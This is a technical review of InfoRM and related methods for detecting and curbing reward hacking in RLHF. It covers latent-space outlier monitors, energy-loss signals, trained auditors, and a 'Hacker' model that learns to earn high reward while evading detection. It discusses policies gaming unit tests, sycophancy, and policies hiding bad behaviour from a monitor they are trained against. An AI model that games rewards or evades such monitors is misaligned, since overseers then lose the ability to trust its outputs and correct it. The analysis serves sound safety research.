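There is some evidence that a policy can improve without moving far in the latent space or raising MOP. GPT-4 preferred the responses of policies trained with InfoRM to those of the SFT model, and those policies' MOP stayed low. But this doesn't show how many of the responses flagged when MOP is high are good, or whether a policy that improved in a more unusual way would be mistaken for a hacked one.

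A footnote in the 2025 paper makes the 1% rate harder to interpret. In it, Miao and colleagues say they apply a "locality-preserving mapping" to the latent vectors to make hacked responses stand out more. They don't specify the mapping or how many dimensions it leaves. The cutoff depends heavily on the number of dimensions, falling from 168 for 128 dimensions to 9.2 for two.

The other footnote describes a filter that removes SFT responses far from the centre so that the rest fit a normal distribution better. The removed responses are still ordinary output from the SFT model. If the filter drops the most unusual 5% and the policy keeps writing responses like them, the test could flag most of these, bringing the false-alarm rate closer to 5% than to 1%. MOP at the start of training would show the actual rate, because the policy is then still the SFT model and every flagged response is a false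 alarm. The MOP curves start low, but the paper gives no numbers.

Miao and colleagues also recommend using MOP to choose β, because MOP rises late in training when β is below 0.1 and stays low when it is 0.1 or above. But raising β strengthens the bottleneck, which can lower MOP either by preventing hacking or by removing the information that would reveal it. At β = 1 the representation collapses, so no response could appear as an outlier, however bad it was. GPT-4's judgements also favoured β = 0.1, so the choice is reasonable here, but a low MOP alone would not justify it.

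To save money, the researchers compared InfoRM with ensembles and other reward models by counting outliers in InfoRM's latent space instead of using GPT-4's judgements. InfoRM's policies had fewer outliers, but this result needs confirmation from a separate measure because the latent space comes from InfoRM itself.

### What the encoder has discarded

If InfoRM's encoder drops a feature completely, two responses that differ only in that feature have the same latent vector and therefore the same distance. A policy optimising InfoRM gains nothing from the dropped feature, because InfoRM computes the score from that same vector. But a policy optimising another reward model may exploit the feature, and this would not show up in InfoRM's latent space.

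The flattery experiment by Li and colleagues is a likely example. Their standard reward model learned to use the planted phrase, while InfoRM showed no clear sign of doing so. InfoRM is therefore the better reward model for this bias, but it would probably be a poor monitor for a policy that has learned the phrase from the standard model.

Simpler signals might work equally well for the failures that GPT-4 labelled. A program that counts repeated phrases, or looks for nearly identical replies to different prompts, should find the stock refusals. Miao and colleagues compared several distances but did not test simpler signals like these, so it is unclear how much the latent space adds.

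### Energy loss inside the policy

Miao and colleagues also found a sign of hacking in the policy's own activations, which requires no separate encoder. A language model consists of a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers, the hidden state, into another. The researchers define the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers, written ‖h‖₁. The energy loss in a layer is

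ΔE = ‖h_in‖₁ − ‖h_out‖₁

averaged over the tokens of the response. If the absolute values add up to 5,000 before the final layer and 4,200 after it, the energy loss is 800.

In four language models, the final layer's energy loss rose gradually during reinforcement learning. It rose most for responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked under the same three criteria. Energy loss in earlier layers changed less consistently.

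The proposed explanation is that energy loss limits how much a response can depend on its prompt. Miao and colleagues prove the bound

I(prompt; response) ≤ average of (ΔE + α)² / (2σ²) + constant

where σ is a positive constant and α is the average output energy minus the average input energy. They conclude that increasing the energy loss lowers the bound as long as the loss is below −α. Above this threshold the bound rises instead, and they leave the effect on relevance as an open question.

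However, −α is by definition the average energy loss. Hacked responses have unusually high losses, so they would tend to fall in the range that the theory does not cover. The first term of the bound is the variance of the energy loss divided by 2σ², so the bound would not change if training raised the loss equally for every prompt. The theory therefore gives little support to the claim that a general increase in energy loss makes responses less relevant.

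The measurements support it better. The researchers tested how much harder a response became to predict when they removed the prompt. The increase was smaller for responses with very high energy loss, which suggests that these responses depend less on the prompt. The stock refusals would fit this description.

Miao and colleagues used the signal in training by subtracting a penalty from the reward, proportional to the absolute difference between the policy's energy loss and the SFT model's on the same prompt. They compared InfoRM with and without this penalty on Llama 3, using GPT-4 as the judge. The version with the penalty won 46% of comparisons and lost 17% on helpful prompts, and won 60% and lost 15% on harmless ones. InfoRM therefore seems to leave weaknesses that the energy penalty can reduce.

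The penalty also reduced the number of outliers in InfoRM's latent space, so the two signals agree. But the researchers validated both against the same GPT-4 criteria, so this agreement doesn't show that either one detects hacking beyond repetition, excessive caution and digression.

### Detectors trained on examples

CSI and MOP need only responses from the SFT model as a reference, while other recent detectors learn from examples of hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a classifier on the activations of language models fine-tuned on either hacking or control examples, and applies it as a model generates text. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) finds a direction by taking the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples from coding tasks. Adjusting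 activations along this direction also reduced hacking in natural-language tasks. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward that a policy has learned and splits it into interpretable features. Over 90% of the outputs flagged using these features were hacked.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier, called the Auditor, to detect reward hacking from a reward model's internal vectors. The method does not require a bottleneck. The examples of exploitation came from a language model, called the Hacker, that learned to obtain high rewards while avoiding detection. The experiments covered sycophancy, length bias and code that games its unit tests.

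The Auditor had an average AUC of 0.82. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen exploit a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine response, so guessing would give 0.5. Beigi and colleagues also report error rates, which the InfoRM papers do not. The Auditor wrongly flagged 4.4–6.8% of genuine responses and missed 5.2–8.6% of exploits.

These error rates look too low for the reported AUCs. A detector that made so few errors on length bias and code gaming would have an AUC of at least 0.89 on each, but the reported values are 0.79 and 0.84. The error rates probably come from an easier set of responses, and performance in a real training run could be worse.

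In another test, Beigi and colleagues used 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses with similarly high proxy rewards. On average, the Auditor rated the genuine responses as 89% likely to be genuine and the exploitative ones as 21% likely. When GPT-4 read only the text, its average scores were 0.78 for the genuine responses and 0.34 for the exploitative ones. An ordinary reward model's representation can therefore contain useful evidence of hacking even if its outliers are unreliable. Extracting that evidence took a trained classifier, however.

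Detectors trained on examples of known exploits are less reliable when the policy finds a new kind. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or length bias and tested on the other reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. When code gaming was used in only training or only testing, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not much better than guessing. A detector that looks for any departure from the SFT model might do better on new exploits, but Beigi and colleagues did not test CSI or MOP.

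They trained policies with InfoRM, and the results show why the definition of hacking matters. The table gives the rates for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Policy | Sycophancy | Gaming of unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| PPO with InfoRM | 43.7% | 36.1% |

InfoRM reduced both kinds of exploitation, but much of the second kind remained. The three signs of reward hacking listed in GPT-4's instructions do not include giving in to a mistaken user or rigging a unit test. Beigi and colleagues did not check whether such responses are outliers in InfoRM's latent space.

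## Can distance in the latent space be used as a training penalty?

Penalising distance in the latent space improved InfoRM's policies, as judged by GPT-4. The gains were mostly on safety prompts, where the bottleneck alone had left some reward hacking. But the penalty also makes the distance less useful as a warning sign, because the policy learns to keep it small.

### Subtracting the distance from the reward

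Miao and colleagues introduced this penalty in 2025 and call it information bottleneck latent (IBL) regularisation. For a response x, the policy receives

r(x) − γ D(x)

where r(x) is InfoRM's score, D(x) is the Mahalanobis distance of the latent vector from those of the SFT responses, and γ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose an ordinary answer scores 1.5 at a distance of 11, and a stock refusal scores 2.5 at a distance of 30. With γ = 0.1, the penalty reduces the ordinary answer's score to 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4 and the refusal's to 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5, so the ordinary answer now scores higher. With γ = 0.01, the refusal would still score higher, by 2.2 to 1.39.

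IBL also penalises the ordinary answer, because SFT responses typically lie at a distance of about 11 from the centre in 128 dimensions. It would not penalise a response exactly at the centre, although hardly any SFT responses lie near there. IBL therefore favours responses that are closer to the centre than typical SFT responses.

Unlike the bottleneck, the penalty also discourages the policy from pushing a latent value to extremes. In the earlier example, long and short answers had means of 0.3 and −0.3, and extreme padding pushed the mean to 5. If half the SFT responses are long and half short, a value of 5 is about 17 standard deviations from their average. With γ = 0.1, the policy does best at a value of about 2.5, because further padding adds more to the penalty than to the score. IBL therefore limits the padding but leaves some incentive for it.

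### Same meaning, different words

The KL penalty lowers the reward for tokens that are unlikely under the SFT model, whatever they mean. Suppose a user asks whether to water a cactus every day. The SFT model would usually write "No, once a fortnight is enough", while the policy has learned to write "Daily watering would rot it, so wait two weeks". If the policy gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.5 where the SFT model gives 0.01, the log ratios add up to about 39. With η = 0.02, the penalty reduces the reward for the new wording by 0.78, although the advice is the same. If InfoRM's encoder gives the two answers similar latent vectors, IBL penalises them about equally.

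The KL penalty for a refusal can be much smaller. The SFT model would rarely begin its answer with an apology, but after an apology the rest of a stock refusal is predictable. If the policy raises the probability of the first token from 0.01 to 0.9 and otherwise matches the SFT model, the log ratio is 4.5 and the penalty is only 0.09. IBL can penalise the refusal more heavily if the encoder places it far from the SFT responses.

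Miao and colleagues describe IBL as a constraint on the distribution of responses, which leaves the policy freer to explore than a constraint on tokens. In practice, it penalises each response separately. It also uses one mean and one covariance for all prompts, whereas the KL penalty compares a response with what the SFT model would write for the same prompt. IBL can penalise an answer that would suit a different question only if the encoder's latent representation reflects the mismatch.

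IBL also takes less compute than the KL penalty. The distance takes about k² operations for k latent dimensions, or 16,384 when k is 128. Miao and colleagues compare this with the compute for the KL penalty, which grows with the vocabulary, typically 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. IBL probably saves more by not having to run the SFT model on every response, as the KL penalty requires, but their comparison omits this.

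### The argument from pessimism

Miao and colleagues claim that IBL is theoretically equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which trains a policy against the worst reward function that is still plausible given the data. They begin by assuming that the reward is linear in the latent vector h:

r(x) = θᵀh(x)

The preference data give an estimate θ̂ of the weights. With high probability, the true weights lie in a confidence set around it:

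(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ B

Here Σ describes how much the features vary in the data, and B controls the size of the set. The comparisons determine a feature's weight fairly precisely if the feature varies widely, but many weights fit the data about equally well if it hardly varies.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives the lowest reward that any weights in the set assign to a response:

worst-case reward = θ̂ᵀh − √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

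Suppose √B is 0.1, and two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The weight on the first is uncertain by 0.1/2 = 0.05 and the weight on the second by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A response with a value of 4 on the first feature could therefore be worth 0.2 less than estimated, and one with a value of 4 on the second could be worth 0.8 less. A value of 4 is 2 standard deviations from zero on the first feature and 8 on the second, so the deduction is 0.1 per standard deviation in both cases.

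This is a Mahalanobis distance from zero. Miao and colleagues turn the penalty into IBL by replacing √B with a tunable weight γ and h with h − v, where v is the average latent vector of the SFT responses.

### Where the equivalence breaks down

The Σ in the confidence set describes differences between preferred and rejected responses, but IBL uses the covariance of SFT responses. The derivation treats these matrices as equal up to a factor of 2, assuming that both responses in a pair are independent draws from the SFT model. In the main experiments, the SFT models were trained on ShareGPT conversations, while the pairs came from Anthropic's existing dataset. The two responses in a pair also answer the same prompt, which affects both latent vectors.

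This dependence can make the penalty too small. Suppose one latent dimension mostly reflects the topic, so that its values for the two responses have a correlation of 0.96. Their difference then has 4% of the variance it would have if they were independent, so the weight on that dimension is five times as uncertain as in the derivation.

The assumption that the features average zero is less of a problem, because InfoRM's KL term pulls latent vectors towards a prior centred on zero, and any shared average cancels out when one response is subtracted from the other. But if the SFT average were zero, v would also be zero and adding it would change nothing. The last step, adding v, therefore corrects for the earlier zero-average assumption, without showing that the corrected formula is still a worst case.

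A reference vector is legitimate if it is subtracted before the search for the worst case, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) do in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Their example has two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both actions have the same first feature, so comparisons give no information about its weight, and the uncertainty about the first action's reward is unbounded. The first action's reward relative to the second depends only on the second feature, whose weight can be learned from the data.

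A more serious gap is that the derivation lets each response have its own worst-case weights, while pessimistic reinforcement learning chooses one set for the whole policy, so the two objectives are not equal. With a single set, the penalty depends on how far the policy's average latent vector is from v. IBL instead averages the distances of individual responses from v. For the SFT model, this average is about 11, even though the distance of the average latent vector is zero.

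Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, developed a similar method, AdvPO, which keeps a single worst case. They prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately. IBL is therefore more cautious than the related pessimistic objective, even if the other assumptions hold.

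InfoRM's reward is not linear either, because a multilayer perceptron computes the score. If it were linear, γ = 0.1 would probably be too weak to stop the policy from moving ever further from the centre. Far out, the penalty rises by 0.1 per standard deviation. For each standard deviation moved in the most rewarding direction, a linear score rises by its own standard deviation among SFT responses. That is likely to be well above 0.1, since a gap of 1 between two scores means a predicted win rate of just 73%. In the earlier example, the penalty eventually outweighed the gain from padding only because padding raised the score by just 0.06 per standard deviation. IBL probably works in practice partly because of features of training outside the theory, such as the shape of the scoring network and the limited number of steps.

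### Results on four language models

Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM alone and against InfoRM with a KL penalty, using the same four language models and GPT-4 judge as before. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the IBL policy won, followed by the percentage it lost.

| Language model | Opponent | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm | Anthropic-Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF |
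|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | InfoRM | 28.2 – 24.2 | 28.6 – 27.6 | 39.2 – 16.3 | 41.3 – 18.1 |
| Llama 2 | InfoRM with KL | 57.0 – 13.0 | 40.6 – 18.6 | 30.0 – 24.2 | 31.5 – 27.3 |
| Mistral | InfoRM | 31.5 – 19.4 | 30.7 – 23.5 | 42.0 – 20.3 | 45.4 – 24.1 |
| Mistral | InfoRM with KL | 50.7 – 15.9 | 44.8 – 17.7 | 33.3 – 27.2 | 36.7 – 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | InfoRM | 31.5 – 28.1 | 34.2 – 21.0 | 34.8 – 19.6 | 36.4 – 18.2 |
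| Qwen2.5 | InfoRM with KL | 51.2 – 17.0 | 42.7 – 20.8 | 31.6 – 27.5 | 34.0 – 21.7 |
| Llama 3 | InfoRM | 25.8 – 20.8 | 25.7 – 21.8 | 43.6 – 17.9 | 42.2 – 17.1 |
| Llama 3 | InfoRM with KL | 62.4 – 16.8 | 50.2 – 11.2 | 32.0 – 26.0 | 31.7 – 24.8 |

IBL won more often than it lost in all 32 comparisons. Against InfoRM alone, it led by 15 to 26 points on the two safety tests and by 1 to 13 points on the other two. The smallest of these leads could easily be due to chance.

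The pattern reverses against InfoRM with a KL penalty. IBL led by 22 to 46 points on Anthropic-Helpful and AlpacaFarm but by only 4 to 12 on the safety tests. The KL penalty evidently made InfoRM's policies safer but much less helpful, while IBL improved safety slightly more without reducing helpfulness.

As with the standard reward model, these margins may partly reflect the KL coefficient, which Miao and colleagues chose from eight values between 0.0001 and 1. A weaker KL penalty might keep much of the safety gain while reducing helpfulness less.

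InfoRM alone lost four comparisons to the standard reward model with a KL penalty, but with IBL it won all four by 7 to 24 points. Adding IBL also largely eliminated the late decline in win rate that InfoRM alone still showed on Anthropic-Harmless.

IBL helped less when training gave less opportunity for reward hacking. In the experiment with two helpful prompts for every harmless one, IBL beat InfoRM by 28.5% to 19.8% on Anthropic-Harmless and by 26.3% to 24.0% on Anthropic-Helpful. IBL also shortened the answers further in the two Llama 2 tests of length, so a judge's preference for long answers is unlikely to explain its wins there.

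### Choosing the penalty weight

In a sweep of γ with Llama 2, the policy's win rate over the SFT model on Anthropic-Harmless was highest at γ = 0.1. Miao and colleagues also used this test for the main results, which may have slightly favoured IBL. They also tracked the share of outliers (MOP) during training. It rose when γ was below 0.1 and stayed low at 0.1 and above, so they recommend 0.1, the smallest of these values, to leave the policy as much freedom as possible.

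The win rate is a better guide here than MOP, which counts responses at a large distance. IBL penalises that distance directly, so a large enough γ should lower MOP whether or not the answers improve. If γ were so large that the score hardly mattered, the policy would do best by writing whatever lay nearest the centre, and its MOP would be close to zero even if its answers were dull or evasive.

### Training against the detector

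The same problem affects the evidence that IBL prevents reward hacking, which Miao and colleagues draw from low MOP and the absence of outliers in their plots. Without the penalty, a policy is not directly trained to stay near the SFT responses, so its distance from them is evidence about its behaviour. IBL trains the policy to stay close, which it can do by producing good responses or by finding bad ones that the encoder places near the centre.

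If the encoder has discarded the difference between a correct fact and a plausible error, IBL does not discourage the policy from producing the error. The penalty limits which latent vectors the policy can reach with a net gain in reward, but the policy can reach them with any text that the encoder maps there.

GPT-4's judgements are a separate check because they are not part of the reward or the penalty. If the policies had only learned to hide bad behaviour from the encoder, they should not have beaten InfoRM so clearly on safety prompts. GPT-4 also labelled fewer responses as hacked with IBL. This supports the claim for repetition, needless refusals and digressions, which GPT-4 was instructed to look for. An error or a flattering tone that misleadingly scores well with both InfoRM and GPT-4 could pass all of these tests.

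The IBL experiments do not include a simulation with a gold reward, which would test the objection more directly. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who measured distance from the preference data in the last layer of a standard reward model. They trained policies based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and used a 13-billion-parameter one as the gold model. Under ordinary PPO, the distance grew as the proxy reward diverged from the gold reward. With AdvPO, the distance stayed stable and the gold reward remained high, so in that experiment the policy did not satisfy the penalty at the expense of quality.

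Zhang and colleagues also tested a penalty on each response separately, which is closer to IBL. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 and human annotators, it beat ordinary PPO by 33.5% to 27.0% on Anthropic's dialogue data and by 50% to 30% on summaries. These results cast doubt on Miao and colleagues' claim that IBL applies only in InfoRM's latent space, because they show that a distance penalty can help without a bottleneck. However, nobody has compared the versions with and without a bottleneck under the same conditions.

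Developers who use IBL need another way to monitor training. A separately trained encoder that isn't used to compute the reward would be less compromised than MOP, though it might miss some of the same problems that InfoRM misses.

### Penalising changes in probability more steeply

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also penalise departures from the starting policy, but they measure them in the probabilities of responses. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r on responses from the SFT model. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations among those responses, they prove that

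true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1 over the policy's own responses. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by 1.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward has risen by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 ≈ 0.38. If χ² is 9, the bound is about −0.38, so the true reward may have fallen.

The chi-squared penalty grows much faster than KL for responses that the SFT model would rarely write. If the policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely as the SFT model does, that response contributes 6.9 (the log ratio) to the KL average and 999 to the chi-squared average. In a simulation that used a larger reward model as the true reward, the SFT model scored 16.37 and a policy trained without a penalty fell to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave a median of 16.81 over five runs, and the best chi-squared penalty gave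 16.94. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), so it is weak evidence that chi-squared is better for language models.

The chi-squared penalty does not use the reward model's encoder, so a policy cannot avoid it by exploiting features that the encoder has discarded. But like the KL penalty, it penalises harmless changes of wording. The guarantee also depends on r, which developers cannot calculate without some measure of the true reward.

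## Why would compression discard a spurious feature and keep a real one?

Compression can discard a spurious feature and keep a real one if the real feature explains the human choices by itself and takes few enough bits to encode. Otherwise, an information bottleneck may keep both features or only the spurious one.

### Details that match by chance

The case for compression is strongest for details unrelated to human preferences, such as whether a response mentions Tuesday. Encoding such a detail adds to the penalty without improving the predictions, so training with a bottleneck removes it.

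Miao and colleagues argue that discarding such details prevents overfitting, because in any finite dataset some of them match the labels by chance. For example, suppose 16 of 100,000 training pairs contain one response that mentions Tuesday, and that response won in 12 of them. Recording this detail takes about 0.0024 bits per pair and provides only 0.00003 bits about the labels. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.00024 bits, eight times the gain, so the bottleneck removes the detail. A standard reward model could use it to lower its training loss, but its predictions on new pairs would not improve.

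A reward model that relies on length isn't overfitting in this sense, because the match between length and preference recurs in new pairs.

### The generalisation bound

Miao and colleagues support their argument with an upper bound on the generalisation error. This is the difference between the reward model's average loss on new samples, R, and its average loss on the training data, R_T. Both InfoRM papers print the bound as

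E[R − R_T] ≤ exp( −(L/2) ln(1/η) ) · √( (2σ²/n) · ln I(X; S) )

where n is the number of training samples, σ reflects how widely the loss varies, L is the number of layers that lose information, and η is a constant below 1. For the proof, Miao and colleagues refer to Zhang, Zhang and Tao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Odometry Learning*, a paper about estimating a camera's movement.

The theorem in that paper contains I(X; S) itself, not its logarithm. A logarithm appears only in a corollary, which replaces I(X; S) with ln |S|, where |S| is the number of values the representation can take. The InfoRM papers seem to have carried the logarithm over from the corollary and mistakenly applied it to I(X; S). Their version cannot be right, because it gives an error of zero when I(X; S) is 1 nat and the square root of a negative number below that. It also understates the benefit of compression.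 Reducing the information from 347 nats to 3.5, the limits calculated earlier for β = 0.001 and β = 0.1, lowers the original bound by a factor of 10 but the InfoRM version by a factor of only about 2.

The original theorem has a problem of its own. Its proof assumes that the prediction is a one-to-one function of the input and the network's parameters, which Zhang, Zhang and Tao concede may be conservative. From this assumption they derive

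I(X; S) ≥ I(X; Θ) + H(X|Θ)

where Θ stands for the parameters. By the definition of mutual information, the right-hand side equals H(X), the entire uncertainty about the input. The theorem therefore applies only to representations that preserve everything about the input, which rules out the compression it is supposed to justify.

The bound comes from *An Information-Theoretic View for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Liu and Tao, 2018), where the information term measures how much the learned weights reveal about the training sample. That is a sensible measure of memorisation, but InfoRM doesn't penalise it. Zhang, Liu and Tao also warn that a small generalisation error does not imply a small test error. For example, the collapsed reward model at β = 1 has zero generalisation error because its loss is equally high on training data and new data.

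Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a sounder bound. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it grows with

√( ( I(X; S | Y) + I(encoder; training data) ) / n )

InfoRM is designed to penalise the first term, I(X; S | Y). The second term measures how much information the encoder retains from its training data. Kawaguchi and colleagues include it because a 2020 counterexample by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues showed that an encoder can overfit even when its representation is highly compressed.

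InfoRM limits what the encoder passes on, but not how much the encoder memorises to produce it. Suppose an encoder acts as a lookup table, memorising which response won each training pair and outputting one value for winners and another for losers. Its representation contains a single bit, which on the training data is entirely about the label, so the bottleneck has almost nothing to remove. But the encoder can only guess on text it hasn't seen, so the reward model is useless on new pairs. Training for only one pass over the data probably does more than the bottleneck to prevent this kind of memorisation.

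### New samples are not a policy's responses

All these bounds concern new samples from the training distribution, whereas optimisation pushes a policy towards responses with high scores. Suppose a reward model gives a far too high score to one kind of response that makes up a millionth of the data. If the loss on any sample is at most 1, this error adds at most 0.000001 to the average loss. A policy trained against the reward model could still learn to write such responses every time.

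The bounds also cannot distinguish real features from spurious ones. If the longer response is preferred in 70% of the training pairs and 70% of new pairs, a reward model based only on length has no generalisation error.

Nor do the bounds explain InfoRM's clearest advantages over a standard reward model, which came on other datasets and during reinforcement learning.

### Does compression explain generalisation?

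The wider claim that networks generalise because they compress comes from research that InfoRM draws on. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015), Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that compression is "necessary for generalization". In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks first fit their data and then gradually lose information about the input, and suggested that this compression explains why the networks perform well.

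Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) found in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* that neither claim holds in general. They reproduced the compression in a small network that used the tanh function, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. With ReLU, a more common function that has no upper limit, the measured information only increased.

The difference came from how the information was measured. In a network without noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is usually infinite, so researchers sort the activations into bins to get a finite number. As training increases the weights, tanh pushes most activations into the two outermost bins, and the measured information for a unit falls towards 1 bit. With ReLU, the activations keep spreading over more bins. Saxe and colleagues also found networks that generalised without compressing, and others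 that did the reverse.

This criticism applies only partly to InfoRM. Its noise is part of the network itself, at least during training, so the mutual information is finite. InfoRM also imposes compression instead of waiting for it to appear. Saxe and colleagues show that networks can generalise well without compression, but they don't show that a deliberate bottleneck is useless.

In another of their experiments, a network received some inputs that mattered for the task and others that did not. As the network learned the task, its information about the irrelevant inputs fell, even though its total information about the input rose. If reward models behave the same way, ordinary training already removes some useless detail. Much of what remains for a bottleneck to remove would then be features that help predict the labels, including spurious ones.

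In *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) again propose that a slow phase of compression follows a fast phase of fitting, a claim that is still disputed. They link the slow phase to cases where networks begin to generalise long after their training error reaches zero. A reward model trained for a single pass over its data would probably stop before any such phase.

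### Prediction per bit

The main objection to InfoRM, which doesn't depend on this dispute, is that a spurious feature can improve prediction more per bit than a real one. This matters because the InfoRM loss in effect adds a penalty of β for each bit in the representation.

Suppose a reward model can encode length and quality. Length takes 1 bit to record which response is longer. It is right about the label 70% of the time, so it provides 0.119 bits about it, as calculated earlier. Quality is right 75% of the time and provides 0.189 bits, but it takes 3 bits to encode, perhaps because it combines separate judgements of accuracy, relevance and clarity. If we treat the two features separately, each stays if the information it provides about the label exceeds the penalty for encoding it.

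Length takes one bit to encode and quality takes three. At a penalty of 0.1 per bit, the total penalty is 0.1 for length, which the model keeps, and 0.3 for quality, which it discards. At 0.03 per bit, the totals fall to 0.03 and 0.09, and the model keeps both. It keeps length at any penalty below 0.119 per bit and quality at any penalty below 0.063, so no penalty removes length while keeping quality.

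This result requires quality to take more bits than length, which isn't obvious. Quality is harder to judge, but the bottleneck penalises only the information that passes through it, not the computation beforehand. If the language model inside the encoder could condense its assessment of quality into 1 bit, quality would survive up to a penalty weight of 0.189. Any weight between 0.119 and 0.189 would then remove length and keep quality, as Miao and colleagues intend.

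The encoder could also add the two features into a single score before the bottleneck. A stronger compression penalty would then make the whole score less precise and leave length's share of it roughly unchanged. We don't know which of these cases is closest to a real reward model, so the example shows how compression can fail but not how often.

### The cost of learning a feature

Networks may prefer length for another reason, which is that it is easier to learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, analyse this preference using the minimum description length principle. A learner that follows this principle chooses the model that minimises

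bits to describe the model + bits to describe the labels, given the model

The number of bits needed to describe a rule is fixed, while the number needed to encode the preference labels with it grows with the number of training examples. Compression therefore favours a simple spurious rule when data are scarce, and a more complex real one once its better predictions save more bits than its longer description adds. For example, a rule based on response length might take 100 bits to describe and one based on quality 10,000. If the quality rule saves 0.07 more bits per pair, it gives the shorter total encoding after about 141,000 pairs.

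Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue. In other tests, a watermark was a highly predictive clue that required the network to memorise many patterns. The networks switched between features at close to the predicted amounts of data, with a correlation of 0.976 between predicted and observed switching points. More data moved them from colour to the digit's shape and, in the watermark tests, still more data moved them from shape to the watermark. Real preference data are messier than these images, and the theory assumes that each candidate model relies on a single feature, whereas actual networks blend several.

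A fixed penalty matters less as the dataset grows, whereas InfoRM applies its penalty, weighted by β, to every training pair. If encoding a real feature at β = 0.1 adds more to the penalty than it takes off the prediction loss, a million more pairs won't restore it. More data or pretraining can make the feature easier to learn, but neither changes the penalty per bit.

### When the spurious feature is redundant

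In the first example, length and quality were separate sources of information. Miao and colleagues instead suggest that annotators value detail, and detailed answers happen to be long. Once a reward model has captured the detail, knowing the length should not help it predict which answer annotators prefer.

The earlier numbers also fit this case. Suppose the longer response is the better one in 90% of pairs, and length predicts the choice only through quality. Length still predicts the choice correctly 70% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. Encoding length as well as quality takes another 0.47 bits but adds no information about the label. The last two columns show the information provided minus the penalty for the bits used.

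| Features kept | Bits encoded | Bits about the label | Net at price 0.03 | Net at price 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0.119 | 0.089 | 0.019 |
| Quality | 3 | 0.189 | 0.099 | −0.111 |
| Both | 3.47 | 0.189 | 0.085 | −0.158 |

At a compression penalty weight of 0.03, the best choice is to keep only quality, so the bottleneck works as intended. At 0.1, the best choice is to keep only length, and the switch happens at 0.035. Stronger compression can therefore make a reward model more dependent on a spurious feature, even when weaker compression would have removed it.

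### What the theory guarantees

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) worked out when a bottleneck leads to the right features in simple linear models. They considered data from several environments, such as photographs taken in different places. The real features are related to the label in the same way in every environment, but this relation can change for the spurious features.

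The first example has a real feature that always equals the label and a spurious one that usually does. If the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time, a representation of both contains 1.47 bits. The real feature alone takes 1 bit and still predicts every label, so a bottleneck selects it. Ordinary training can reach the same solution, but more slowly. When the bottleneck has reduced the spurious feature's weight to 0.1% of the real feature's, the ratio is still at least 9% under ordinary training.

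Ahuja and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for linear classification. A bottleneck is enough when the real features contain everything the input reveals about the label, apart from random noise. The real features must also separate the classes by a margin, and in new environments they must take only values seen in training. The spurious features may take new values. This is encouraging for reward models, because a policy that pads its answers produces lengths absent from the training data.

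The guarantee fails when a spurious feature provides extra information about the label. In another example, the label depends on whether two real features differ, with some random errors, and the spurious feature is a copy of the label with fewer errors. Encoding the real features takes 2 bits, while the spurious feature takes 1 bit and predicts the label better, so a bottleneck would exclude the real features.

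Ahuja and colleagues consider invariance as a remedy, which requires a single predictor to be optimal in every training environment. A predictor that relies on a spurious feature fails this test if the feature's reliability varies between environments. But their guarantee for this case covers linear regression and requires more than twice as many environments as the input has dimensions. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that would mean over 8,000 sources of preference data.

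Their experiments broadly follow the theory. On a synthetic task where the real features were fully informative, with three environments, the error rate was 42% with ordinary training, 45% with invariance and 0% with a bottleneck. On a task where they were only partly informative, with six environments, the rates were 33%, 14% and 26%, though results varied widely between runs. Using both methods together was sometimes worse than using one, as on the first task with six environments, where the combination had an error rate of 43%, compared with 2% for the bottleneck alone.

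### General compression or a named bias

Li and colleagues raise a similar objection in proposing DIR, writing that general compression "cannot guarantee the mitigation of inductive biases" because the objective does not constrain the biased attribute. The examples above support this, since whether length survives compression depends on how well it predicts the choices and what else the representation contains.

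Miao and colleagues argue that correcting particular biases, such as length bias, does not address reward misgeneralisation itself. An information bottleneck does not require the biases to be identified first, so it can weaken one that nobody has noticed.

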